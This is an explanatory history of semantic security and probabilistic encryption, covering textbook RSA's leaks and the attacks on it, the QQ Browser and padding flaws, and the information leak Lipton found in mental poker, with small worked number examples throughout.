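# Semantic security and the computational definition of encryption in the early 1980s

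## Public-key encryption and the number theory behind it

Semantic security is a definition of what an encryption scheme must hide from an eavesdropper. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed it as students at the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it in 1982. It was the first definition of secrecy for public-key encryption to take account of how much computing an eavesdropper can do. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) require that whatever someone can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form, they can also efficiently compute without the encrypted form. They also built a scheme that meets this requirement, provided that a very old problem about square numbers is as hard to solve as it appears. Understanding the definition and the scheme requires some familiarity with public-key encryption and the arithmetic of remainders.

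### A key that anyone may read

The plaintext is the message before encryption, and the ciphertext is what the sender transmits in its place. In a conventional cipher, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which one must send to the other by a safe route, such as a courier or registered mail, before they can exchange encrypted messages. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) considered this unworkable for the computer networks they expected to carry ordinary business. A network of $n$ users contains $(n^2 - n)/2$ pairs who may want to talk privately, and each pair needs its own key, so a thousand users would need 499,500 keys. Two firms with no prior dealings also will not delay their first conversation until a courier delivers a key.

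Diffie and Hellman proposed to split the key in two. Each user generates a pair of procedures, $E$ for enciphering and $D$ for deciphering. The user puts $E$ in a public directory, next to a name and address, and never sends $D$ anywhere. Anyone who wants to write to Alice looks up her $E$, applies it to the plaintext and sends her the result, and Alice applies $D$ to get the plaintext back. The pair has to satisfy four conditions:

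- $D$ undoes $E$.
- Both are easy to compute.
- For almost every key, nobody can feasibly derive from $E$ an easy procedure that does the work of $D$.
- Users can feasibly generate matching pairs.

Security depends on the third condition, since an eavesdropper can also read the directory. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996) point out in *Public-Key Encryption* that an attacker on a public-key scheme can always use the public key to encrypt plaintexts of his own choosing and examine the resulting ciphertexts. Diffie and Hellman considered this difficult to arrange in practice against a conventional cipher.

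The mathematical model for $E$ is the trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but only someone who knows a secret, the trapdoor, can efficiently invert. Diffie and Hellman started from the simpler idea of a one-way function $f$, where computing $f(x)$ from $x$ is easy, but for almost all values $y$ it is infeasible to find any $x$ with $f(x) = y$. They compared a trapdoor function to a combination lock, which anyone with the combination can open in seconds but a skilled locksmith needs hours to open. The definition of a trapdoor function concerns only recovery of the whole input, so a function could satisfy it and still allow an eavesdropper to work out something about $x$, such as its last digit.

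In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had no practical example of public-key encryption. They gave an illustration, which they called useless, in which a message of $n$ bits is enciphered by multiplying it by an invertible matrix. The matrix is public and its inverse is private. Enciphering takes about $n^2$ operations and inverting the matrix takes only about $n^3$, so the attacker works at most $n$ times as hard as the honest user.

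### Arithmetic with remainders

The first workable trapdoor function came from modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number $n$, called the modulus. For example, if $n = 77 = 7 \times 11$, then $9^2 = 81$ leaves a remainder of 4, which is written $9^2 \equiv 4 \pmod{77}$.

Of the numbers from 1 to 76, 60 share no factor with 77. This count is written $\phi(n)$ for a general number $n$, and it equals $(p-1)(q-1)$ when $n$ is the product of two different primes $p$ and $q$. Here it is $6 \times 10$. Euler proved that if $M$ shares no factor with $n$, then $M^{\phi(n)} \equiv 1 \pmod n$. So modulo 77, the 60th power of any such number is 1, and the 61st power is the number itself, as are the 121st, the 181st and so on. Raising to one exponent therefore undoes raising to another if the product of the two exponents is one more than a multiple of 60. The exponents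 7 and 43 meet this condition, because $7 \times 43 = 301 = 5 \times 60 + 1$. For example, the 7th power of 2 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77, and the 43rd power of 51 leaves a remainder of 2.

Computing the decryption exponent 43 from the encryption exponent 7 is easy for anyone who knows the number 60. Anyone who can factor 77 into 7 and 11 can calculate 60 as (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). When the modulus has 200 digits, factoring it is the hard step.

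### The RSA function

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned this into an encryption method, which now carries their initials. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, published in February 1978, give the following steps:

1. The receiver picks two large random primes, $p$ and $q$, and keeps them secret.
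2. She multiplies them to get the modulus $n = pq$, which she publishes.
3. She picks a large random number $d$ that shares no factor with $(p-1)(q-1)$. This is the private exponent.
4. She computes the public exponent $e$, the number for which $e \cdot d$ is one more than a multiple of $(p-1)(q-1)$, and publishes it beside $n$.
5. The sender writes the plaintext as a number $M$ between 0 and $n-1$ and sends the ciphertext $C$, the remainder of $M^e$ on division by $n$.
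6. The receiver raises $C$ to the power $d$, takes the remainder again, and has $M$.

Step 6 works for the reason given above: the two powers together raise $M$ to $e \cdot d$, which is one more than a multiple of $\phi(n)$. (If $M$ happens to share a factor with $n$, a separate argument for each prime gives the same result.)

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman give a small example with $p = 47$ and $q = 59$, so that $n = 2773$, with $d = 157$ and $e = 17$. They number the letters of the alphabet from 01 to 26 and encipher "ITS ALL GREEK TO ME" two letters at a time. The first block, "IT", becomes 0920, and its ciphertext is the remainder when $920^{17}$ is divided by 2773. Because 17 is 16 + 1, this takes four squarings and one more multiplication. Squaring 920 four times, and taking the remainder each time, gives 635, 1140, 1836 and 1701. Multiplying 1701 by 920 and taking the remainder gives the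 ciphertext 948. Repeated squaring makes the method practical even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman wrote that no technique existed for proving an encryption scheme secure, and that the only available test was whether anyone could think of a way to break it. They then considered several possible attacks. An attacker might try to factor $n$. For a 200-digit modulus, the length they recommended, the fastest method they knew would need about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3.8 billion years at one microsecond per operation. The attacker might instead try to compute $\phi(n)$ without factoring $n$, but that is no easier, because anyone who knows $n$ and $\phi(n)$ can easily find the factors. With $n = 77$ and $\phi(n) = 60$, for example, the sum of the primes is $77 + 1 - 60 = 18$ and the square of their difference is $18^2 - 4 \times 77 = 16$, so the difference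 is 4 and the primes are 11 and 7. Finding $d$ directly would also let the attacker factor $n$.

The remaining attack is to undo the $e$-th power modulo $n$ without learning $d$ or the factors of $n$. Rivest and colleagues were "reasonably confident" that this problem was intractable, but they had no proof. They thought it might be possible to prove that any general method of breaking RSA yields a factoring method, but they had not managed to do so, and they challenged their readers to break the scheme. Every attack on their list, if it succeeds, gives the attacker the private key or the whole plaintext. They did not discuss what an attacker might learn without recovering either.

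### Squares modulo 77

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme uses a different question about numbers modulo $n$, one with a yes-or-no answer. A number is a quadratic residue modulo $n$ if it is the square of another number modulo $n$, and a non-residue if it is not. (Throughout, the numbers in question share no factor with $n$.)

Four is a residue modulo 77, since $2^2 = 4$, and its other square roots are 9, 68 and 75. Six is a non-residue. Squaring all 60 candidates would show this, but it is quicker to use the factors 7 and 11. If 6 were a square modulo 77, it would also be a square modulo 7, because 7 divides 77. But the nonzero squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4. Six is not a square modulo 11 either, where the nonzero squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9.

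Conversely, a number that is a square modulo both 7 and 11 is also a square modulo 77, because the Chinese remainder theorem combines a root modulo 7 with a root modulo 11 into a root modulo 77. The number 4 has two roots modulo each prime, 2 and $-2$, and the four ways of pairing them give its four roots modulo 77.

The squares modulo a hundred-digit prime are too numerous to list, but there is a quick test for whether a number $a$ is a residue modulo an odd prime $p$. The test raises $a$ to the power $(p-1)/2$ and takes the remainder modulo $p$. The result is 1 if $a$ is a residue and $-1$ if it is not. For 4 modulo 7 this gives $4^3 = 64 \equiv 1$, and for 6 it gives $6^3 = 216 \equiv -1$. Repeated squaring makes the power quick to compute. Goldwasser and Micali put the number of steps needed to decide whether a number is a residue modulo $n$, given the factors of $n$, at roughly the cube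 of the length of $n$. The factors are therefore a trapdoor for this question, as they are for RSA.

Without the factors, one can still get part of the answer. The Jacobi symbol of $a$ modulo a prime is $+1$ if $a$ is a residue and $-1$ if it is not, and the Jacobi symbol modulo $n = pq$ is the product of the symbols for the two primes. Modulo 77 there are four possible cases:

| Number | Symbol modulo 7 | Symbol modulo 11 | Jacobi symbol modulo 77 | Residue modulo 77? |
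|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

A number with symbol $-1$ cannot be a square, because it must fail to be a square modulo one of the primes. A symbol of $+1$ does not determine whether a number is a square. For example, 4 and 6 both have symbol $+1$, but only 4 is a square.

The Jacobi symbol is defined using the prime factors of the modulus, but anyone can compute it without knowing them. Rivest and colleagues give a short program for this, which they use in testing whether large numbers are prime. At each step, the program halves the number if it is even, or swaps it with the modulus and takes a remainder if it is odd, and keeps track of the sign. For 6 modulo 77, halving 6 to 3 contributes a sign of $(-1)^{(77^2-1)/8} = (-1)^{741} = -1$. Swapping 3 and 77 contributes $(-1)^{(3-1)(77-1)/4} = (-1)^{38}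 = +1$, and reducing 77 modulo 3 leaves 2. Halving 2 to 1 contributes $(-1)^{(3^2-1)/8} = -1$. The product of the signs is $+1$, found without using the factors 7 and 11.

Of the 60 positive numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 30 have symbol $-1$. The other 30 have symbol $+1$, and 15 of these are residues. The same even split holds for any product of two different odd primes, so someone who knows only that a number's symbol is $+1$ has just an even chance of guessing whether it is a residue. Goldwasser and Micali knew of no efficient way to do better for large $n$ with unknown factors. They noted that Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801. Nobody could prove that it was hard, so they assumed it was.

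### The one earlier definition, and the dates

In 1949, Claude Shannon defined a cipher as perfectly secret if seeing any ciphertext leaves unchanged the probabilities an eavesdropper assigns to the possible messages. The definition allows the eavesdropper unlimited computation. Goldwasser (2002) explains in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* that a cipher can meet it only if the secret key is at least as long as the message (strictly, at least as large as the message's information content).

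No public-key scheme, however long its keys, can be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Diffie and Hellman saw that the public key determines the private key, so such an attacker can search until he finds it. A definition of security for public-key encryption therefore had to limit the attacker's computing power, and developing and refining one took ten years.

- November 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key encryption.
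- April 1977: Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977) describe RSA in a technical memo at MIT. The journal article follows in February 1978.
- 1979: Shamir, Rivest and Adleman propose "mental poker", a method for playing cards at a distance with encrypted cards. (Goldwasser and Micali's reference list dates it to 1978.)
- 1979: Michael Rabin proposes a variant of RSA that squares the message, and ties the difficulty of inverting it to factoring.
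- January 1981: Richard Lipton points out that players of mental poker can compute one bit of information about cards that should stay hidden.
- December 1981: Goldwasser and Micali issue a Berkeley memorandum on a public-key scheme that encrypts one bit at a time.
- 1982: They present their conference paper on probabilistic encryption and mental poker in San Francisco.
- 1984: The journal version appears, with two definitions of security and a proof that one implies the other.
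- 1986: Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, an MIT master's thesis that includes joint work with Micali, repairs some technical choices in the original definitions and proves that the repaired versions are equivalent.

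## Textbook RSA: what deterministic encryption reveals

Textbook RSA applies the RSA function directly to the message, with no random digits mixed in, as in the six steps of the previous section. It is a form of deterministic encryption, meaning that the same plaintext always gives the same ciphertext under a given public key. Nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to undo the RSA function when the modulus is large and its factors are secret. But because the key is public, an eavesdropper can run the encryption herself as often as she likes, which is enough to recover many messages without undoing the function.

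### Guessing the message

Take $p = 61$ and $q = 53$, so that $n = 3233$, with the public exponent 17. A voter sends one of the letters A, B or C, written as 65, 66 or 67, which are the standard computer codes for those letters. The eavesdropper intercepts the ciphertext 2790 and encrypts all three candidates with the public key:

| Vote | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 2790 |
| B | 66 | 524 |
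| C | 67 | 641 |

The eavesdropper has learned that the vote was A without factoring 3233 or finding the private exponent. A 200-digit modulus would hardly have slowed her down, since three encryptions are still quick. The work depends on the number of plausible messages. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, call this attack a forward search. They mention PINs among the small items that people encrypt with public keys, and a four-digit PIN takes at most 10,000 trial encryptions. Even when the eavesdropper cannot guess a message, she can tell when someone has sent it twice.

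The same attack would break the example that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used to introduce their scheme. It enciphers two characters at a time, and 26 letters and a space make only $27 \times 27 = 729$ pairs, so an eavesdropper could encrypt every pair in advance and use the results as a codebook. This is partly because the modulus is tiny. With a 200-digit modulus, a block can hold about a hundred letters, and nobody can list every text of that length. But the eavesdropper only has to list the texts that this sender might have sent, and that list is short for a form letter whose only blank is an amount of money.

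### Two objections to trapdoor functions

Goldwasser and Micali's first objection was that a trapdoor function $f$ might be easy to invert when its input $x$ has a special form. Real messages are not random numbers, and a function that is hard to invert on a random input could be easy to invert on English sentences encoded as numbers.

In RSA, the messages 0, 1 and $n - 1$ always encrypt to themselves. By a formula from Menezes and colleagues, there are 25 such messages in total for $n = 3233$ and exponent 17. With primes of realistic size, messages that encrypt to themselves are a negligible share of all messages. Short messages are a more serious problem when the exponent is small. If the exponent is 3, the modulus has 200 digits and the message has at most 66, then the message's cube has at most 198 digits. Taking the remainder therefore changes nothing, and the eavesdropper can recover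 the message with an ordinary cube root.

Goldwasser and Micali's other objection was that $f(x)$ might hide $x$ as a whole but still reveal part of it. They illustrated this with the powers of a number $g$ modulo a prime $p$, where $g$ is chosen so that its powers give every nonzero remainder. For a suitable large prime, nobody knows an efficient way to find $x$ from the remainder of $g^x$. But the last binary digit of $x$ is easy to find, because $x$ is even exactly when $g^x$ is a quadratic residue modulo $p$. To test this, an eavesdropper raises $g^x$ to the power $(p-1)/2$ modulo $p$, which gives $1$ for a quadratic residue and $-1$ otherwise. With $p = 11$, $g = 2$ and $x = 7$, she sees the remainder of $2^7 = 128$, which is 7. She computes $7^5 \equiv -1 \pmod{11}$ and concludes that $x$ is odd.

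One could hope to avoid this by choosing a better function. For deterministic public-key encryption, Goldwasser and Micali showed that no choice will do, and the argument takes only a line or two. Let $B(x)$ be true when the ciphertext $E(x)$ is an even number. Anyone who sees the ciphertext can evaluate $B$ by looking at the last digit, so the ciphertext reveals a fact about the plaintext. In the vote above, 2790 and 524 are even and 641 is odd, so one glance shows whether the voter chose C. (If all the ciphertexts happened to be even, some other binary digit would serve, because different plaintexts must have different ciphertexts.)

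Whether $E(x)$ is even is a contrived fact of little interest when the message is a random number from an enormous set, but it helps an eavesdropper who has a list of candidate messages. She can use the public key to compute $B$ for each candidate and cross off those that do not match. Each further digit of the ciphertext shortens the list again. A secret-key cipher also produces even and odd ciphertexts, but an eavesdropper without the key cannot work out which plaintexts produce which.

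Goldwasser and Micali wanted encryption to hide all partial information, whatever the eavesdropper already believes about which messages are likely. A deterministic public-key scheme cannot do that, so they turned to probabilistic encryption, which uses fresh random bits to give each plaintext many possible ciphertexts.

### RSA preserves the Jacobi symbol

RSA also reveals a less contrived fact, the Jacobi symbol of the plaintext. The Jacobi symbol of a product is the product of the Jacobi symbols, so the symbol of $M^e$ is the symbol of $M$ raised to the power $e$. The exponent $e$ is odd because it must share no factor with $(p-1)(q-1)$, which is even. Raising $+1$ or $-1$ to an odd power leaves it unchanged, so the ciphertext has the same Jacobi symbol as the plaintext. Anyone can compute this symbol from the ciphertext without knowing $p$ or $q$.

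In the vote, 65 has Jacobi symbol $-1$, while 66 and 67 have symbol $+1$. The ciphertext 2790 also has symbol $-1$, so an eavesdropper can tell that the vote is A without any trial encryptions.

If a message is several hundred bits long and the eavesdropper knows nothing about it, the symbol only halves the number of possible messages, and nobody knows how to use it to recover the rest of the message. RSA can leak the symbol and still be hard to invert. The leak matters when one bit is most of the secret, as in the card game in the next section.

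### One message to three people

The broadcast attack, which carries the name of the computer scientist Johan Håstad, recovers the whole plaintext. It exploits a choice made for speed. Encrypting with the exponent 3 takes only two multiplications, so a group of users might all adopt it, each with a modulus of their own. Menezes and colleagues describe what happens if someone then sends the same message $M$ to three of them:

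1. The eavesdropper collects the three ciphertexts, which are the remainders of $M^3$ on division by $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$.
2. With the Chinese remainder theorem she finds the only number $x$, from 0 up to but not including $n_1 n_2 n_3$, that leaves those three remainders.
3. $M^3$ also leaves those remainders. Since $M$ is smaller than each modulus, $M^3$ is smaller than their product, and so $x = M^3$.
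4. She takes the ordinary cube root of $x$.

For example, let the moduli be 85, 253 and 1189 and the message 42. The ciphertexts are 53, 212 and 370, none of which is a perfect cube. The product of the moduli is 25,569,445, and the only number below it that leaves all three remainders is 74,088, which is $42^3$. The first two ciphertexts alone would not be enough, because $85 \times 253 = 21{,}505$ is smaller than 74,088.

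Changing the message slightly for each receiver is still unsafe if the eavesdropper knows how it was changed. Menezes and colleagues recommend appending a fresh random string to the message before each encryption, which they call salting.

### Short keys

Public-key encryption is slow, so people mostly use it to send a short random key for a faster conventional cipher, which then encrypts the message. Boneh, Joux and Nguyen (2000), in *Why Textbook ElGamal and RSA Encryption Are Insecure*, showed that if the key is encrypted with textbook RSA, an attacker can often recover it with far less computation than trying every key, even though it is random.

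Their attack uses the fact that the product of two RSA ciphertexts is the ciphertext of the product of the two messages. Suppose the key $M$ happens to be the product of two smaller numbers, $M_1$ and $M_2$. Then the ciphertext $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{C}{M_2^e} \equiv M_1^e \pmod n.$$

The eavesdropper makes a table of $M_1^e$ modulo $n$ for every small $M_1$. Then, for each possible $M_2$, she divides $C$ by $M_2^e$ modulo $n$ and looks for the result in the table. A match gives her $M_1$ and $M_2$, whose product is the encrypted key.

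For example, suppose the ciphertext is 2790 and the plaintext has seven binary digits, so there are 128 possibilities. The eavesdropper tabulates the 17th powers of 1 to 16 modulo 3233. For $M_2 = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, the eavesdropper then divides 2790 by $M_2^{17}$ modulo 3233 and looks for the result in the table. When $M_2 = 5$, the 17th power is 3086, and the division gives 47, since $3086 \times 47 \equiv 2790 \pmod{3233}$. The table lists 47 as the 17th power of 13, so the plaintext is $5 \times 13 = 65$.

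The attack fails if the key has no suitable pair of factors. Boneh and colleagues factored large numbers of random integers to find out how often a pair exists:

| Key length in bits | Limit on $M_1$ | Limit on $M_2$ | Share of keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2^{20}$ | $2^{20}$ | 18% |
| 40 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{22}$ | 39% |
| 40 | $2^{20}$ | $2^{25}$ | 50% |
| 64 | $2^{32}$ | $2^{32}$ | 18% |
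| 64 | $2^{33}$ | $2^{33}$ | 29% |
| 64 | $2^{34}$ | $2^{34}$ | 35% |
| 64 | $2^{30}$ | $2^{36}$ | 40% |

For a 64-bit key with both limits at $2^{32}$, the attack computes about eight billion modular powers, while an exhaustive search has $2^{64}$ keys to try, or about 18 billion billion. The table takes up about 34 gigabytes and can be reused for every message sent under the same public key. Boneh and colleagues also ran the attack on 40-bit keys under a 512-bit modulus, using one workstation of the time. With the lower limits, building the table took three minutes and each search took less than ten. A longer modulus makes each power slower to compute but doesn't increase the number of powers, because the attack doesn't depend on factoring $n$.

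### Padding

In practice, the solution is to pad the message. The sender combines it with fresh random digits in a fixed format and applies the RSA function to the result, and the receiver removes the extra digits after decrypting. An eavesdropper who guesses the message now has to guess the random digits too. Three copies of a message become three unrelated numbers. A padded key is nearly as long as the modulus, which makes it far too large to attack with a table of small factors. An eavesdropper can still compute the Jacobi symbol, but it is the symbol of the padded number and depends on the random digits.

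Padding can be insecure even when the underlying function is hard to invert. Goldwasser and Micali examined the simplest case, sending a single secret bit. The sender might pick a long random number, put the secret bit in an agreed position, and encrypt the result. But a function that is hard to invert can still reveal the bit in that position. For example, exponentiation modulo a prime reveals the last bit of the exponent $x$.

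A refinement, which Goldwasser and Micali credit to Donald Johnson, hides the position too. The sender builds a 100-bit number, using the first 7 bits to specify one of the other 93 positions. He puts his secret bit in that position and fills the rest at random. Goldwasser and Micali answered that a function could be hard to invert and still reveal the first 7 bits and one of the remaining 93. An eavesdropper would then know the secret bit whenever it fell in the exposed position, which happens one time in 93, and by guessing the rest of the time she would be right in about 50.5% of cases. The hardness of inverting the function does not rule out this small advantage or a larger one.

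Version 1.5 of PKCS #1, an RSA standard from 1993, also used padding without a proof of security. It places at least eight random bytes before the message. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack on this format, which a later section describes. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had presented Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP) in 1994, with a proof in an idealised model where all parties share access to a perfectly random function. The older format has been slow to disappear. *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification* (Kario, 2024), a draft for the body that publishes internet standards, still proposed deprecating it.

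### RSA products in the 1980s

RSA in any form protected very little commercial traffic in the 1980s, so there is little reason to think that textbook RSA protected much traffic before anyone noticed these problems. In ACM's *Oral History of Ron Rivest* (2016), Rivest recalls that finding one large prime on a computer of the late 1970s took many minutes, perhaps half an hour. He and his colleagues tested the method by writing messages to each other.

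MIT received the RSA patent in 1983, and around then the three inventors founded a company, RSA Data Security. They planned to put RSA chips into secure telephones, but there was no market for the telephones and there were problems with the chip supplier. By 1986 the company was close to failure. It turned to licensing software, and Lotus Notes, a program for office communication, was one of the first products to use it under license. Rivest remembers an office of 10 or 20 people that visitors mistook for a branch. He says the market did not really exist until the web arrived in the 1990s.

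Neither Rivest's recollections of the company nor the bare formula in a paper or textbook establishes how the few early products prepared a message before encrypting it. An engineer could add padding that the formula leaves out. Anyone who claims that textbook RSA was widely deployed in those years would have to show it product by product.

The early designers have a reasonable defence. In 1978 they were publishing a function and challenging readers to break it, when no definition existed from which they could have learned what else an encryption scheme needed. In Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable*, Rivest describes much of the work before Goldwasser and Micali as heuristic, and says that the need for randomness in encryption "was surprising to many people." Johnson's suggestion shows that at least one person was mixing random digits into messages before there was a theory of why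 it helped.

The defence is limited because Rivest, Shamir and Adleman presented the function as a complete method of encryption, and the guessing attack needs only the public key. The defence also does not extend to later writers. Boneh and colleagues complained in 2000, sixteen years after Goldwasser and Micali's journal article, that many textbooks still did not treat padding as an integral part of RSA.

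### QQ Browser

The best documented case of textbook RSA in mass use, QQ Browser, is much more recent. Knockel, Ristenpart and Crandall (2018) analyzed this mobile web browser from the Chinese company Tencent in *When Textbook RSA is Used to Protect the Privacy*. It had hundreds of millions of users, 16 million of them outside China, and regularly sent Tencent's servers the phone's serial number, nearby wireless networks and the address of every page visited.

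An earlier version protected this data with an RSA modulus of only 128 bits, which the public website Wolfram Alpha could factor in less than a second. Tencent responded by lengthening the modulus to 1024 bits but still added no padding. In the new version, the browser chose a 128-bit key for AES, a conventional cipher, used it to encrypt the data, and encrypted the key itself with textbook RSA. The server decrypted the RSA part, kept only the last 128 bits as the AES key, and replied only if the data decrypted with that key made sense.

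Knockel and colleagues found that an attacker who had recorded one session could recover its key by opening 128 connections of her own. Multiplying a ciphertext by $2^e$ modulo $n$ doubles the hidden message, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. A four-digit key is enough to show the method. Suppose the key is 1011 and the server keeps only the last four digits:

1. The attacker shifts the hidden key three places, to 1011000. The server keeps 1000, in which the only unknown digit is the first.
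2. She guesses that this digit is 0 and encrypts a request of her own with the key 0000. The server does not reply, so the digit is 1.
3. She shifts the original key two places instead, to 101100, and the server keeps 1100. She already knows that the second digit is 1, so she tries 0100. Again there is no reply, and the next digit is also 1.
4. She shifts by one place and then by none, and learns one more digit each time.

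Recovering the real key takes 128 such steps. Shifting the key by up to 127 places gives a number of at most 255 bits, which fits inside the 1024-bit modulus. Knockel and colleagues implemented the attack, tested it and informed Tencent.

This is a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the adversary gets the key's owner to decrypt ciphertexts of her choice. She must contact the server, and to read every user's sessions this way, she would generate over 99% of its traffic. The attack of Boneh and colleagues needs no contact with the server, but with both limits at $2^{64}$, it would recover about 15% of 128-bit keys and require a table of about 295,000 petabytes.

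A passive eavesdropper had an easier route that did not depend on RSA. The browser generated each AES key from the time of day in milliseconds, and Knockel and colleagues found the right key in fewer than 70,000 guesses. The missing padding also let an eavesdropper check each guess by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the recorded ciphertext.

### Recent failures of padding

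Some software uses RSA without padding or pads it incorrectly, although a 2022 lecture at UC San Diego described padding as universal in practice. QQ Browser omitted padding. Oberon PSA Crypto, a software library, included it but used a string of zeros where OAEP calls for random bytes, in all versions up to 1.5.1. The Swiss government's cybersecurity centre published this flaw in August 2025 and rated its severity as low. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-9071 Detail* (2025), an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, the flaw made RSA deterministic again, so guessable messages lost their confidentiality, repeated messages became recognisable, and the security proofs no longer applied.

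A similar mistake had a worse effect in PingID, a product for confirming logins. According to GCVE's *Use of RSA Algorithm without OAEP*, a listing of known software flaws, misconfigured padding allowed an attacker to prepare a dictionary of ciphertexts in advance and bypass the second login check for offline users. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia discovered the problem, which became public in April 2023. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either flaw when it assessed them in 2025.

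## Mental poker and the bit that leaked

Goldwasser and Micali came to their definition through a card game. Robert Floyd, a computer scientist at Stanford, had asked whether two people who do not trust each other could play a fair game of poker over the telephone. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that a fair deal is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power, then gave a protocol intended to be fair when their computing power is limited.

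Chess works over the telephone because both players see the whole board. Poker players need private hands, and without physical cards anyone could claim to hold four aces. Shamir and colleagues set the following requirements:

- Each player knows his own hand and has no information about the other's.
- No card is in both hands, and every possible hand is equally likely.
- Players can draw or show cards later without exposing the rest of their hands.
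- After the game, each player can check that the other did not cheat.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose the deck has only three cards, X, Y and Z, and Alice and Bob exchange messages until each has one card. Both make random choices in private, so the same messages can be consistent with different hands. Shamir and colleagues ask which cards Alice could hold, given the messages.

If Alice could hold only one card, Bob can identify it by trying every random choice she might have made. If she could hold any of the three, whatever card Bob holds might also be hers. So Alice must have exactly two possible cards, and by the same argument, so must Bob.

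But any two pairs from a deck of three share a card, say Z. Some private choices by Alice are consistent with the messages and give her Z, and some private choices by Bob are consistent with the same messages and give him Z. Both can happen in the same deal, so the method sometimes gives both players the same card. The argument extends to larger decks and hands.

The proof allows Bob unlimited time to try Alice's possible choices. Shamir and colleagues left the contradiction between their two results as a puzzle, hinting that each player could work out the other's hand if breaking the code were not so difficult. In their method, the messages determine Alice's cards, and she relies on Bob being unable to compute them. Public-key encryption also relies on an opponent being unable to do the necessary computation.

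### Dealing with two padlocks

Michael Rabin suggested a physical analogy for the method. Bob locks each card in its own box, using identical padlocks, and sends Alice the shuffled boxes. She picks five for his hand and returns them. She then picks five for herself, adds her own padlock to each and sends them to Bob, who removes his padlocks and returns the boxes. Alice can now open them, and Bob has not seen her cards.

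This requires commutative encryption, in which two people can add and remove their layers in any order. Shamir and colleagues used exponentiation modulo a number whose factors both players know, such as a large prime $p$. Each player picks a secret key that shares no factor with $p-1$ and encrypts a card by raising its number to that power modulo $p$. The order of encryption doesn't matter because $(m^A)^B$ and $(m^B)^A$ are both $m^{AB}$. Unlike in RSA, the encryption exponent must stay secret, since anyone who knows it and $p$ can compute the decryption exponent.

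For example, let $p = 23$, Bob's key be 3 and Alice's key be 5:

1. Bob encrypts every card, shuffles the deck and sends it to Alice. Card 4 becomes 18, the remainder of $4^3 = 64$, and card 5 becomes 10, the remainder of $5^3 = 125$.
2. Alice returns some cards at random, and Bob decrypts them to get his hand.
3. Alice picks other cards for herself and encrypts them again with her own key. If she picks 18, it becomes 3, the remainder of $18^5$.
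4. Bob removes his layer by raising each of these cards to the power 15, which undoes the power 3. The 3 becomes 12, which is card 4 under Alice's key alone.
5. Alice raises 12 to the power 9, which undoes the power 5, and gets card 4.

After the game, both players reveal their keys and check each other's play. Shamir and colleagues required that it be infeasible to find a false key that would turn one card into another, or to work out a key from a card and its encrypted form. Working out the key means recovering an exponent from a power modulo a large prime, which appears to be hard.

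### Lipton's observation

The rules of the game forbid players from learning anything about each other's cards, but these conditions on the encryption only prevent players from finding or faking keys. Richard Lipton showed in a 1981 short course of the American Mathematical Society that the encryption could meet the conditions and still leak information about the cards.

The keys must be odd, for the same reason as in RSA, and an odd power leaves the Jacobi symbol unchanged. Modulo a prime, the symbol shows whether a number is a quadratic residue, so encryption preserves this property too. In the example, cards 4 and 18 are both residues modulo 23, since $2^2 = 4$ and $8^2 = 64 \equiv 18$. Cards 5 and 10 are both non-residues. The quick test for prime moduli gives 1 for 4 and 18, and $-1$ for 5 and 10.

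Alice knows the numbers that stand for the 52 cards, so she can check which are residues before the game and run the same test on Bob's encrypted cards when they arrive. If 26 of the cards are residues, the test cuts the possibilities for each hidden card from 52 to 26, which is one bit. Fortune and Merritt (1985), in *Poker Protocols*, put the leak at about a bit per card. Bob can learn as much about Alice's hand, because he sees her cards in step 4 with only her layer of encryption on them.

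Alice can also use the test to cheat when she picks the cards. If 26 of the cards are residues and these include all four aces, she can take her hand from the residues and give Bob only non-residues. Bob then has no aces, and the average number of aces in Alice's five cards doubles from 0.38 to 0.77. Checking the keys afterwards does not expose her, because she used her real key throughout. Which cards are residues depends on the numbers that represent them, so the split need not follow colour or rank, although Fortune and Merritt describe the leak as revealing a card's colour.

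### Re-encoding the deck

The obvious repair is to represent every card by a residue. Half of the nonzero numbers modulo $p$ are residues, so one can add a few digits to each card's name and change them until the test gives 1, which takes about two attempts on average. The test then gives the same result for every card, before and after encryption.

According to Fortune and Merritt, Lipton discussed this repair and others and noted that there was still no guarantee of security. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk on the history of her work, Goldwasser recalled that Lipton suspected any encoding with the properties the game needs might leak something.

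In *Cheating at Mental Poker* (1985), Don Coppersmith showed that re-encoding the deck can leave a much larger leak. Every nonzero number modulo 23 is a power of 5, so card 4 is $5^4$ and card 5 is $5^1$. Encryption multiplies the exponent by the key, so a key of 3 turns these cards into $5^{12} \equiv 18$ and $5^3 \equiv 10$. Lipton's test amounts to checking whether the exponent is even or odd, which an odd key cannot change.

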